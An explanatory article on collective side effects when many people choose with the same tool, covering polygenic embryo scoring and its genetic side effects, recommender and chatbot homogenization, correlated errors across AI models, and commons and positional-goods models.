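# Collective side effects when many people choose with the same selection tool

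## What does it mean for many people to choose with the same tool?

A selection tool is a score, a ranking or a generator that many people use to pick among options. Examples include genetic scores for embryos, hiring software, the feed on a video site and a chatbot that suggests plots or headlines. People use these tools because they help, but when uptake (the share of a population that uses the tool) is large, their separate choices can also change the population as a whole in ways no single user intended. This change is called a population-level side effect, and it may be good, bad or unimportant to everyone.

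Suppose a couple in fertility treatment has five embryos and wants to transfer one, and a company has scored each embryo for its risk of type 2 diabetes. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Genomic Prediction, the first firm to sell such scores, claims that choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five lowers the child's risk from 30 to 20 percent. If the claim holds and millions of couples chose with the same score, diabetes would presumably become rarer. So would the genetic variants that the score counts against an embryo, along with any other effects of those variants, which none of the parents looked at. Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one variant affects several traits.

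A writer who is stuck on a short story might ask a chatbot for a plot and, within seconds, get a workable one about a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from the future. If millions of writers sent similar requests to the same model, many of them would get similar plots, and readers would keep encountering them. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a pattern of this kind in a 2024 experiment, in which AI ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike.

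### How an embryo gets its score

Embryo selection means choosing which embryo from in vitro fertilization (IVF) to transfer to the womb. Doctors stimulate the ovaries with hormones and collect the eggs, and a laboratory fertilizes them and grows the embryos for several days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo. Orchid, one company in this market, asks for about five cells from the part that will become the placenta. The laboratory copies and reads the DNA in those cells, software turns the result into scores, and the parents choose. Clinics already used similar biopsies to look for extra or missing chromosomes, or for a single faulty gene such as the one that causes cystic fibrosis.

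Most common diseases, and traits like height, have no single gene behind them. A polygenic score handles these by summing the estimated effects of many genetic variants into one number. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies. Researchers collect DNA and measurements from a large number of people, often hundreds of thousands, and go through the genome position by position. Wherever people commonly differ, the researchers check whether those who carry no copy, one copy or two copies of a variant also differ, on average, in the trait. This gives an effect per copy, and it is usually tiny. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts a height-increasing variant at 0.1 to 1 millimeter per copy. The score is then a weighted sum:

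score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

If one variant is worth 0.5 millimeters per copy and another is worth 0.3, an embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 1.3 millimeters from them. The software adds up such contributions across thousands or even millions of positions. Everyone who buys the same score gets the same weights, apart from any adjustment for ancestry, so two couples who have never met will mark down their embryos for the same variants.

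Ranking helps only as far as the embryos differ. Each embryo inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so the scores of one couple's embryos spread around the couple's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two embryos is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five about 1.2 and the best of ten about 1.5, so the first few extra embryos matter most. Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* cites a 2019 paper in *Cell* which estimated that choosing among ten viable embryos with the scores then available would add 2.9 centimeters of height or three IQ points. Astral Codex Ten reports that Herasight, a newer seller, advertises a gain of six to nine IQ points from its predictor.

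The scores are still weak predictors. By Porneso's figure, they capture on average about 10 percent of the differences between people in a trait. Most of the underlying studies used people of European ancestry, and the predictions are less accurate for everyone else. Association studies also pick up some effects of the homes people grew up in, because parents pass on genes and surroundings together. Parents choosing among their own embryos need scores that predict differences between siblings, and those effects don't help with that. Herasight therefore tests its scores on pairs of siblings.

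Kevin Mitchell of Trinity College Dublin told Majalla that selection on such scores works across many offspring, as in animal breeding, but is less sure to work for a single child. That gives parents reason to doubt that a score is worth buying, but the scores can still shift a population if enough couples use them. A gain of three IQ points is small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings. Over a million families, those differences average out and the gain remains, provided that the score measures what it should.

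### Who sells embryo scores in late 2026

The best-known sellers are four American companies. Genomic Prediction came first, in 2019, with a test called LifeView (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). Its Embryo Health Score covers heart disease, diabetes, certain cancers and mental health conditions (Femtech Insider, 2025). Orchid also tests only for health conditions. It covers 21 polygenic conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, breast cancer and severe obesity, and charges $2,500 per embryo.

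Herasight predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ as well as disease, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), an NPR report. The full service costs up to $50,000. A comment under *The practical guide to superbabies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a health-only version, without IQ, for about $20,000. Nucleus Genomics offers the longest list. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the company says it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index, hair color, eye color and intelligence. It also offers predictions for baldness, acne and left-handedness. Nucleus charges about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos, on top of the cost of IVF.

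Buyers can easily misread the companies' numbers. This fall Nucleus announced that its newest model could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. Komando (2026) points out in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that this is the gap between the worst and best embryos in a batch. The parents' realistic alternative is an average embryo, so the relevant figure is roughly half the gap, and one outside analysis put it at about five points. In September the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye color; the company will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

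Relative reductions in disease risk can be misleading. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body of US fertility doctors, gives an example in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026). Selection may lower a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 percent, but only 0.34 percent of Americans have the disease, so the absolute risk falls by just 0.12 percentage points. A couple with a family history has far more to gain. Herasight claims that if both parents have type 2 diabetes, testing ten embryos lowers a risk of 40 to 60 percent by 12 to 20 percentage points. ASRM says that clinics should not offer polygenic screening as a clinical service for now, and that selection for traits such as height or intelligence lies outside reproductive medicine.

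Uptake of embryo scoring is still very low. In May 2026 the companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens of children, possibly hundreds, had been born as a result. IVF accounted for 100,000 American babies in 2024, or 2.8 percent of the total, which implies about 3.6 million births. Three hundred screened children would be fewer than one in ten thousand of that year's births. Even if every American IVF patient bought a score, uptake would stop at 2.8 percent unless IVF itself spread. It may well spread, because David Sable, an investor and former fertility doctor, expects the price of the whole process to fall to around $15,000, roughly what one cycle costs now. Nearly three-quarters of Americans say they would use polygenic screening if they were already going through IVF, but Britain bans it. Effects on a population are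 therefore only a future possibility, in a few countries.

### What recommenders and chatbots do

Uptake of recommenders and chatbots is already high. A recommender selects the few items that a given user will see from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. The classic method starts from an enormous table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a mark wherever a user watched, bought or liked something. Nearly all of the table is empty. The software looks for users with similar rows and fills the blanks with guesses. If people who liked nine particular films also tend to like a tenth, the site offers the tenth to someone who has seen the nine. The software then adds clicks on the items it shows to the table, so an early recommendation can lead to another. Unlike an embryo score, a recommender gives each user a personal list, but one program computes all the lists from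 the same pooled records. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Amazon and Spotify all use more elaborate versions of this method, and the largest of them have billions of users.

Chatbots have hundreds of millions of weekly users. The language model behind a chatbot generates text one word fragment at a time. Its developers have trained it on a vast body of text to estimate how likely each possible next fragment is, and the program draws one at random according to those estimates. Two writers who send similar requests therefore get separate random draws from the same distribution. Common plots get most of the probability because they fill the training text. Developers then usually train the model further on answers that human raters preferred, which tends to make a few safe choices even more likely.

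Writers are much more likely to get the same plot when a model strongly favors some plots over others. Suppose a model proposes one particular plot 30 percent of the time. Two writers would both receive it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of cases, and about three hundred of a thousand writers would get it. If the model drew evenly from a thousand plots, two writers would match in only 0.1 percent of cases. Switching to another company's chatbot may help less than one would hope, since developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

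### Less variety is not yet harm

Variety can shrink within one person's choices or across people, and either can happen without the other. Suppose Ana listens only to jazz, Ben only to metal and Carla only to folk. A recommender introduces them to one another's music, and a year later each of them divides their time evenly among the three genres. Each person now hears more variety than before, but all three listen to the same mix. A recommender can also narrow each user's listening to a different small range of music, so that individuals hear less variety while the population stays as mixed as ever. Homogenization means a fall in variety across people, which a study can't detect by counting how many genres the average user plays.

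A loss of variety isn't always harmful. If embryo selection made diabetes rare, people's blood sugar would be more alike, and hardly anyone would regret it. To show harm, one has to identify someone who ends up worse off and explain how the loss of variety caused it. For example, an applicant would be harmed if every employer rejected them because they all used the same faulty program. A reader who couldn't find a story without a lighthouse in it would also be harmed, though far less seriously. Even in such cases, the tool's benefits to its users may outweigh the harm.

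Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. It can produce homogenization, but not always, since a single recommender can suggest different things to different users. Homogenization can also happen without algorithms, as when fashion leads people to dress alike.

### Two origins of the worry

In bioethics the question goes back at least to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents order traits for their children, within certain moral limits, and counted it as a great virtue that no central authority would fix the future human type. Later bioethicists, including Chris Gyngell and Thomas Douglas, have asked whether private purchases might add up to a result that the parents themselves would not want. ASRM raises a version of this concern when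 it warns that a focus on disease could inadvertently limit genetic diversity. Delian Asparouhov, whose venture firm Founders Fund has invested in Nucleus, defended private choice by telling Majalla that everyone who picks a partner selects genes: "If this is eugenics, then so is Hinge." But people who choose partners by their own judgment favor different traits, whereas buyers of one embryo score share a set of weights. Hinge, a dating app, also runs its own recommender, so its users share a selection tool too.

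Computer scientists took the word monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. In 2003 Dan Geer and other security experts warned that because Microsoft dominated operating systems, a single flaw could expose most of the world's computers at once. This concern is about shared mistakes, while bioethicists have worried more about a shift in what people are like. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the argument to hiring. In their mathematical model, employers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse hires, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment.

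## When do individually good choices add up to a collective harm?

Individually good choices usually don't add up to a collective harm. If a tool leaves each of its users better off and affects nobody else, it does no collective harm however many people use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe an exception, in which employers all adopt the more accurate algorithm and then hire worse people. Exceptions arise in three ways: small side effects add up, many users make the same mistake at once, or one person's use of a tool reduces what everyone else gets. Each of these does harm only under certain conditions, and a real case can involve more than one.

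### Side effects that add up

The simplest population-level side effect is a sum:

population change = uptake × average change per user

Genomic Prediction's diabetes score is claimed to cut risk from 30 to 20 percent. If half of all American parents used the score and every child started from the same 30 percent risk, the average risk across the generation would fall by half of 10, or 5 percentage points. In a year with 3.6 million births, that would mean 180,000 fewer people who eventually get diabetes.

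Suppose the same choices also raised each selected child's risk of another disease by one percentage point. That would add 18,000 cases among the children born each year. The gain and the side effect grow in proportion as more couples select, so if the two diseases are equally bad, the gain is ten times the side effect at any level of uptake.

So individually good choices add up to a collective harm only if users misjudge the trade or the harm falls on someone else. Users can easily misjudge it when the side effect is too small to notice in one child and the company's report leaves it out. If the other disease became 12 percentage points more likely instead of one, every couple would be making a bad trade, and the collective harm would be the total of those bad trades. Better information would prevent much of that harm.

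Informing people about a harm changes their choices less when the harm falls on others. Economists call such a harm an externality. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the example of a polluter whose own share of the damage from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. He may fully understand the damage and still have no selfish reason to stop. *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (Gyngell and Douglas, 2014) makes the same point about parents, who would probably give little weight to social or environmental harms that fall mostly on other people's children.

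It can also be hard to say that any one user did anything wrong. Gyngell and Douglas borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a thousand people each press a button and together cause one instance of torture, although no single press makes a difference the victim can feel. They argue that a government could still stop people from pressing, much as it bans burning household waste.

### Mistakes that many users share

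A tool can be right on average and still be wrong about a lot of people at the same time. How much this matters depends on the correlation between users' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let N be the number of users, s² the variance of each user's error (the square of its standard deviation) and r the correlation between any two of them. The sum of the errors has N variance terms of s² each and N(N − 1) terms of r × s² for the pairs. Dividing by N² gives

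variance of the average error = s² [r + (1 − r)/N]

With s = 1 and a million users, unrelated errors almost cancel out, and the average error has a standard deviation of 0.001. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.55. Adding users barely lowers it, because only the second term shrinks as N grows.

Dividing 1 by the bracket in the formula gives the number of independent judgments a group is equivalent to. For a million users at r = 0.3, that number is about 3.3. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies this to AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. Errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten got 67.6 percent of answers right, and a single agent got 70.2 percent. That difference is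 within the margin of error, which suggests that the nine extra copies did not improve accuracy.

Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, and when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. Jo (2026) similarly warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that if some questions are harder than others, models will fail on the same ones even if nothing else connects them.

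A high correlation between people's errors doesn't prove that the tool is to blame, because their errors would overlap without it too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. If human judgment already has r = 0.3, a tool with r = 0.4 and a smaller s may reduce both individual errors and the average error, since the average error depends on s² × r as well as on N.

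Correlation also doesn't change the expected number of mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a person who applies to several firms, each of which uses a model that might wrongly reject them. Suppose there are five firms and each model has a 10 percent chance of error. The probability that all five wrongly reject the applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, if the errors are independent, and one in ten if the firms share one model. In both cases, the applicant receives an average of 0.5 wrongful rejections.

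A person rejected by four firms can still get a job at a fifth. Rejection by all five is a systemic failure, and it does far more than five times as much harm as one rejection. A shared dataset can cause this failure even when firms train separate models. If a group makes up one in a thousand people, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on the sample lacks data about the group.

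Hedden and Raghavan object that if the number of jobs is fixed, about the same number of people will end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. When every firm rejects an applicant, the job that applicant might have had goes to someone else. This is a good reply to the claim that shared errors must increase unemployment, but it doesn't help the person who was rejected for no good reason.

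Shared errors raise the total harm when losses that happen together do more damage than the same losses spread out. Suppose a town's hospital has 500 beds. If 400 people need one this year and another 400 next year, everyone gets a bed. If all 800 fall ill this year, 300 go without, although the total number of patients is the same. Gyngell and Douglas worry about embryo selection for this reason. They describe a gene with one variant that protects against malaria but raises susceptibility to HIV. Parents in a place where HIV is the bigger threat would sensibly choose the other variant, and if nearly all of them did, a malaria outbreak could hit the whole population at once. They admit that vaccines and drugs might reduce the harm, but doubt that medicine will always keep up.

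### Payoffs that depend on other users

In the hardest cases, users understand the tool, it makes no errors, and they still end up worse off than if nobody had used it. Suppose that each user gains b and causes a total harm of c, which falls evenly on all N people, the user included. One more user bears only c/N of the harm they cause, so using the tool pays whenever b is greater than c/N. If everybody uses it, each person gains b and suffers c. The trap is therefore

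c/N < b < c

Let b = 10, c = 15 and N = 1,000. A user gains 10 and bears 0.015 of their own harm, so they come out 9.985 ahead of where they would be without the tool, no matter what the others do. Here is what happens as uptake grows (rounded):

| Uptake | Each user | Each non-user | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +2.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Two-thirds | 0 | −10 | −3.3 |
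| Everyone | −5 | none left | −5 |

Users are better off than before until uptake passes two-thirds, so early reviews of such a tool would be positive. But the population as a whole loses from the first user onward. Once everyone uses the tool, a person who quits only does worse, going from −5 to about −15.

People fall into this trap more easily in a large group. Someone living alone would bear the full 15 and not use the tool, but with two people, each would bear only 7.5. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that members of large organizations have little reason to contribute to a common good because each receives only a small part of it.

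Hardin's example is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin puts at nearly +1, and bears "only a fraction of −1" of the overgrazing. With exactly those numbers, the village would break even. Once the pasture is full, the village loses because one more animal does more damage than it is worth, but each herdsman still has the same reason to add another. The simple model keeps c constant, but on a real pasture c rises with the size of the herd.

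Many commons survive anyway. Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons* notes that Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for showing that local communities can manage shared resources without rules from above. Villagers can watch each other's cows and agree on a limit. Couples who buy the same embryo score, or writers who use the same chatbot, mostly don't know one another, so they are less able to do the same.

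The shared resource can also be a rank. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods". *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) describes his use of the term as referring to scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Leadership jobs are one of Hirsch's examples. When more people stay in education longer to compete for these jobs, candidates need more schooling to get the same jobs, while the number of jobs hardly grows.

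The economist Robert Frank uses the term "positional good" for goods whose value depends strongly on comparison with what others have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he asks readers whether they would rather have a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot houses or a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot ones. Most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house. But when the choice is between vacations, most choose the longer one, even if everyone else gets more time off than they do. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little time off, much as countries in an arms race spend too much on weapons.

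Frank's later article, *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), uses the example of job candidates who start wearing custom-tailored suits. With the numbers above, a candidate who pays 5 for a suit and gains 15 in better job prospects comes out 10 ahead, while the other candidates together lose 15. If everyone buys a suit, nobody's prospects change and each candidate has lost 5. Some bioethicists think height works the same way. *Assume the Positional*, a published reply to Frank, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that the case for taxing it is overstated.

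Creative work has a milder version of the problem, because an idea loses value when many people have it. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, model a writer who uses AI only if the benefit exceeds the cost of resembling other users. The cost is

v × (1 − e^(−XD))

where v is the value of being distinctive, X is the number of other users and D measures how much more alike the model's outputs are than those of unaided people. If v = 15, D = 0.01 and the benefit is 10, a writer with 50 fellow users is still about 4 ahead. At 110 the gain is gone and further writers stay away.

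In this model, crowding harms only people who use the AI, and they can avoid it by stopping, so the harm is self-limiting. When people choose freely, most of the benefit is lost, but no one's net benefit falls below zero. If the AI's outputs are no more alike than human ones, D is zero and crowding does no harm at any level of uptake. Azad and Baten tested three AI models on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, and all three produced more similar outputs than people did. They acknowledge that the exact formula is a convenient assumption.

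Public knowledge may be a more serious case. Programmers who work through a problem on a public forum leave an answer for others, which usually doesn't happen when they ask a chatbot. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this kind of by-product. In the model, more accurate AI advice helps at first, but if people respond by sharply cutting their own effort, general knowledge can eventually vanish even though the advice each person gets is good.

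Kallel and El Louadi (2026) review the evidence in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. Questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But people may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or spent the time they saved on harder problems whose solutions they do share. The collapse in the model depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge, which seems to me its weakest part.

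### When similar choices help

People can also miss out on a collective benefit when each does what is best for themselves. If something has a downside of 10 for the person who uses it and a total benefit of 15 shared by everyone, each person will leave it alone, although all would be 5 better off if they all used it. Vaccination is partly like this. It makes a person less likely to get ill, which is reason enough for many people. It may also make them less likely to infect others, but they get no reward for that. As more people get vaccinated, the disease becomes rarer and others have less personal reason to do so, so uptake can stall below the level that would be best for everyone.

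Technical standards work differently, because they become more useful to each user as more people adopt them. The first person with a new type of charging plug can't borrow a cable from anyone. Once most people have it, buying anything else is a nuisance, and the rest join without any pressure. People benefit from making the same choice here, although a whole population can get stuck with a mediocre standard because nobody wants to switch alone.

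In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people in a negotiation could ask an AI for advice or coaching, or let it negotiate for them. Letting the AI negotiate also benefited the other parties, but people disliked giving up control, so too few did it. When a tool benefits others as well as its user, the collective harm comes from people using it too little.

### A checklist

Six questions help to tell whether a particular selection tool is likely to cause a collective harm.

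- Who bears the cost? If users bear it themselves and know about it, most will stop when the tool is no longer worth it. Costs that fall on non-users or later generations, or very thinly on everyone, give them no such reason.
- How alike are the choices? What counts is how much more alike they are than they would be without the tool.
- How high is uptake? Embryo scores are still far too rare to shift the population, but chatbots are not.
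- How strongly does the tool select? Taking the best of ten embryos moves the score about two and a half times as far as taking the best of two. A suggestion that people mostly ignore hardly selects at all.
- Do the effects accumulate? Children pass their genes on, whereas a dull headline is forgotten by tomorrow. Accumulation can also hide a problem at first. If a body of public knowledge loses a tenth of its stock each year and new contributions drop to half of what is needed to replace it, the stock is only 5 percent smaller after one year but about a third smaller after ten.
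- Does feedback arrive in time to correct mistakes? Type 2 diabetes often appears in middle age, so parents choosing an embryo today may wait decades to learn whether the score was right. A recommender gets clicks within seconds, but only on what it shows. Hedden and Raghavan proved, for a simple model with two options, that people who share one record and always take the option that looks best are more likely to miss the better one in the long run than separate groups are. An unlucky start can be enough to make everyone abandon it. A little random experimentation helps, and most large platforms do some. Learning too fast can be a problem as well: Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found that an AI system that pools people's knowledge can't reliably improve what they learn if it updates too quickly.

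## What happens to a child's other traits when parents select on one genetic score?

On average, a child's other traits shift slightly, in the direction their correlation with the score predicts. Selecting against one disease usually lowers the risk of another or changes it too little to matter to one family. Education is the best-known exception, because genetic variants associated with longer schooling are also associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder, autism and anorexia.

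These shifts differ from bad luck, which averages out over many couples. Suppose a couple picks the embryo most likely to have green eyes, and it happens to have the highest cancer risk of the batch. Another couple choosing for green eyes may end up with the embryo that has the lowest risk. But if the variants behind green eyes also affect cancer, choosing for green eyes changes the average cancer risk. Animal breeders call this change a correlated response.

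### How far a second trait moves

Let i_n be how far the best of n embryos scores above the couple's average, measured in standard deviations among that couple's embryos. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. When couples pair up at random, differences among siblings make up half of the population's variance, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the population's.

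Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, tested this rule on real genomes from a schizophrenia study and a Crohn's disease study. They paired the participants in each study into 5,000 virtual couples and simulated up to 20 embryos per couple. The variance among embryos was about 4 percent below the expected half for schizophrenia and 14 percent below for Crohn's disease, so the rule slightly overstates what parents can gain.

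Measured in the population's standard deviations, choosing the best of five embryos raises the score by 1.16 × 0.71, or 0.82, compared with choosing at random. With ten embryos the figure is 1.09. The last step is to multiply by b, the number of standard deviations by which a trait changes among siblings for each standard deviation of the score:

change in a trait = i_n × 0.71 × b

The same formula applies to the trait the parents want and to every other trait, but b differs. For the trait they want, b is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, puts that share at 4.9 percent for the IQ scores then available, which makes b about 0.22. An IQ standard deviation is 15 points, so the best of ten embryos gains 1.09 × 0.22 × 15, or about 3.6 points.

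For a second trait, b is a product:

b = a × r_g × h

Here a is the score's accuracy, which is its correlation with the true genetic value of the first trait (1 for a perfect score). The genetic correlation r_g, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how strongly and in which direction the genetic influences on the two traits are related. The last term, h, is the square root of the second trait's heritability, the share of the differences between people in that trait that comes from their genes.

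Selecting for one trait can shift another only if the two share genetic influences. The shift is larger if the other trait is highly heritable. More accurate scores don't solve this problem, because they increase the side effect in the same proportion as the benefit.

### Which correlations carry over to an embryo

Two traits can be genetically correlated because one variant affects both, which is called pleiotropy. Parents who choose an embryo for one of the effects also get the other. Traits can also be correlated because a variant that affects one lies close on the chromosome to a variant that affects the other. A parent usually passes on neighboring stretches of DNA as a block, so choosing an embryo for one variant usually brings the other. This kind of correlation can fade over many generations as the blocks break up.

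Other correlations come from the way people choose partners. If well-educated people tend to have children with tall people, a pattern geneticists call assortative mating, their children inherit variants for both traits, and the two sets of variants become correlated across the population. But among a couple's own embryos, variants on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so choosing for education mostly won't also select for height.

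The home can also create a correlation. Parents who carry variants for longer schooling may smoke less around their children, which makes those variants look as if they protect the lungs. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so choosing among them would not change the child's exposure to smoke. Differences between ancestry groups can mislead in a similar way, because groups often differ in both their genes and how they live.

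Studies of unrelated people mix all of this together. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* uses data on Norwegian families to separate the effects of a child's own variants from those that reflect the parents. According to *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, some genetic correlations shrink substantially when researchers estimate them within families.

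This applies to good side effects as well as bad ones. Gusev cites a 2022 study by Howe and colleagues in which genetic variants associated with longer schooling correlated with lower body mass index, less smoking and less inflammation among unrelated people, but these correlations moved toward zero among siblings. A company that promises such health benefits from an education score may be describing the advantages of growing up in an educated family.

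Some of the family results are hard to explain. In one analysis of cognitive ability that Gusev discusses, the effects of variants in children had a correlation of −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants in their parents. Taken literally, this would mean that genes that make a child brighter tend to make a parent worse at raising bright children. Gusev suspects an unknown bias, and warns that most scores come from studies of unrelated people and so mix the two effects in unknown proportions.

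### Education and bipolar disorder

The education score predicts much smaller differences within families. Among ten unrelated people of European ancestry, the one with the highest score will on average have 1.55 more years of schooling than a random member of the group. That estimate falls to about 1.36 years for embryos because they will grow up in a different environment from the adults in the original studies. The smaller spread among siblings would by itself lower that further, to 0.96 years. The estimate for ten embryos of one couple is only 0.53 years, mainly because much of the score's predictive power comes from the family.

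*Associations between common genetic variants and income provide insights about the socio-economic health gradient* supports a drop of this size. It attributes only about a quarter of the variance explained by an income score to people's own genes, and cites almost the same figure for education. Because b scales with the square root of the variance explained, it falls to about half its value.

For any one child, even the 0.53 years is very uncertain. The 95 percent range runs from 3.2 fewer years of schooling to 4.2 more.

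The same choice raises the child's estimated risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0 to 1.16 percent, a relative increase of 16 percent, or one extra case for every 625 selected children. Geneticists model the underlying trait as a hidden scale called liability, which follows a bell curve, and people above a threshold get the disease. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean if 1 percent of people are affected, and 2.27 if 1.16 percent are. The average liability of selected children is therefore only about 0.06 standard deviations higher.

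Small shifts have large relative effects on rare diseases because a bell curve is thin at its edge. For a disease that affects 20 percent of people, the same shift of 0.06 would raise the risk to about 21.6 percent. The relative increase would be only 8 percent, but there would be ten times as many extra cases as for the rare disease.

Gusev calculated that selecting on a perfect education score would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. The formula gives the same answer. With his genetic correlation of 0.28 and heritability of 0.20 for bipolar disorder, liability rises by 1.09 × 0.28 × √0.20, or 0.14 standard deviations, which raises a risk of 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. He also assumes that the genetic correlation, which was estimated in unrelated people, is equally strong among siblings, so his figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

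These numbers bear on an argument by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and discloses a conflict of interest concerning Herasight. He argues that if a child became a high school valedictorian and got into Harvard, hardly any parents would worry that the child now had a slightly higher risk of anorexia, and he asks why they should worry when selection produces the same thing. He adds that selecting for one trait should usually raise that trait more than it raises a loosely related one.

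I think he is right about most cases, but education is close to an exception. The genes that matter among siblings explain only about 4 percent of the differences in schooling, compared with 20 percent for bipolar liability. Selecting on a perfect score would increase schooling by 0.22 standard deviations and bipolar liability by 0.14, almost two-thirds as much. If the genetic correlation between them were 0.5, bipolar liability would increase more than schooling. The valedictorian has also already succeeded, whereas parents choosing an embryo are accepting a small risk of serious illness in exchange for a probable few months of school.

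### Trading a rare disease for a common one

Lencz and colleagues simulated the trade-off for diseases in general. In their simulation, each of a million couples had several embryos scored for two diseases and chose the one with the lowest score for the first disease. Each score explained 10 percent of liability. The two diseases were negatively correlated, so lowering the risk of one raised the risk of the other. The researchers describe such correlations as uncommon and typically about −0.1. The strongest they found in a large database was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease.

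With five embryos, the risk of the second disease changed as follows. The last two columns are simple conversions of the relative increases:

| How common the second disease is | Relative increase at −0.1 | Relative increase at −0.3 | Extra cases per 10,000 children at −0.1 | Extra cases per 10,000 children at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6% | 22% | 6 | 22 |
| 5 percent | 6% | 16% | 30 | 80 |
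| 20 percent | 3.5% | 11% | 70 | 220 |

If the first disease affects 1 percent of people, the same choice cuts its risk by about half, which prevents 50 cases per 10,000 children. When the second disease is just as rare, the trade is clearly good. But if the second disease affects 20 percent of people, then even with a typical correlation the choice causes 70 new cases of it while preventing 50 of the first. Parents might still want the trade if the first disease is schizophrenia and the second is hay fever, but they can only decide if someone tells them about both.

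There may be real pairs like this. In data from UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers, the scores for type 1 diabetes and major depression are moderately negatively correlated, and depression is far more common. But the depression score predicts depression only very weakly, and people with type 1 diabetes don't have less depression than others, so we can't safely conclude that avoiding one causes the other.

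The size of the side effect also depends on how parents use the score. Lencz and colleagues find that if parents only rule out embryos in the top 2 percent of risk and choose among the rest at random, the risk of the target disease usually falls by less than 10 percent. Most batches contain no such embryo, so the rule usually doesn't affect which embryo parents choose, and other traits hardly change either.

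### Why most side effects may be good

Many diseases tend to occur together. A person with high cholesterol is more likely than others to have heart disease, and the genetic scores for the two have a correlation of about 0.22, one of the strongest among common diseases. Parents who select against one will usually also lower their child's risk of the other a little.

Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, tested this with an index that combines scores for 20 diseases. Some of them are affiliated with Genomic Prediction, which sells an index of this kind. They sorted older adults from UK Biobank into random groups of five, picked the person with the best index in each group, and looked up who had become ill. The people they picked had significantly lower rates of 15 of the 20 diseases, and none of the 20 was more common. For heart disease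 and type 2 diabetes, the reduction was more than 40 percent. They also found no significant harm for 11 diseases that the index didn't include.

The members of these groups were unrelated, which makes the results look better than they would be for embryos, so the researchers repeated the test with 21,539 pairs of siblings. Again they found no significant increase in any disease, but fewer of the reductions were significant. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, a post by a competitor, Herasight, points out that for 11 of the 20 diseases the reduction among siblings was not significantly different from zero.

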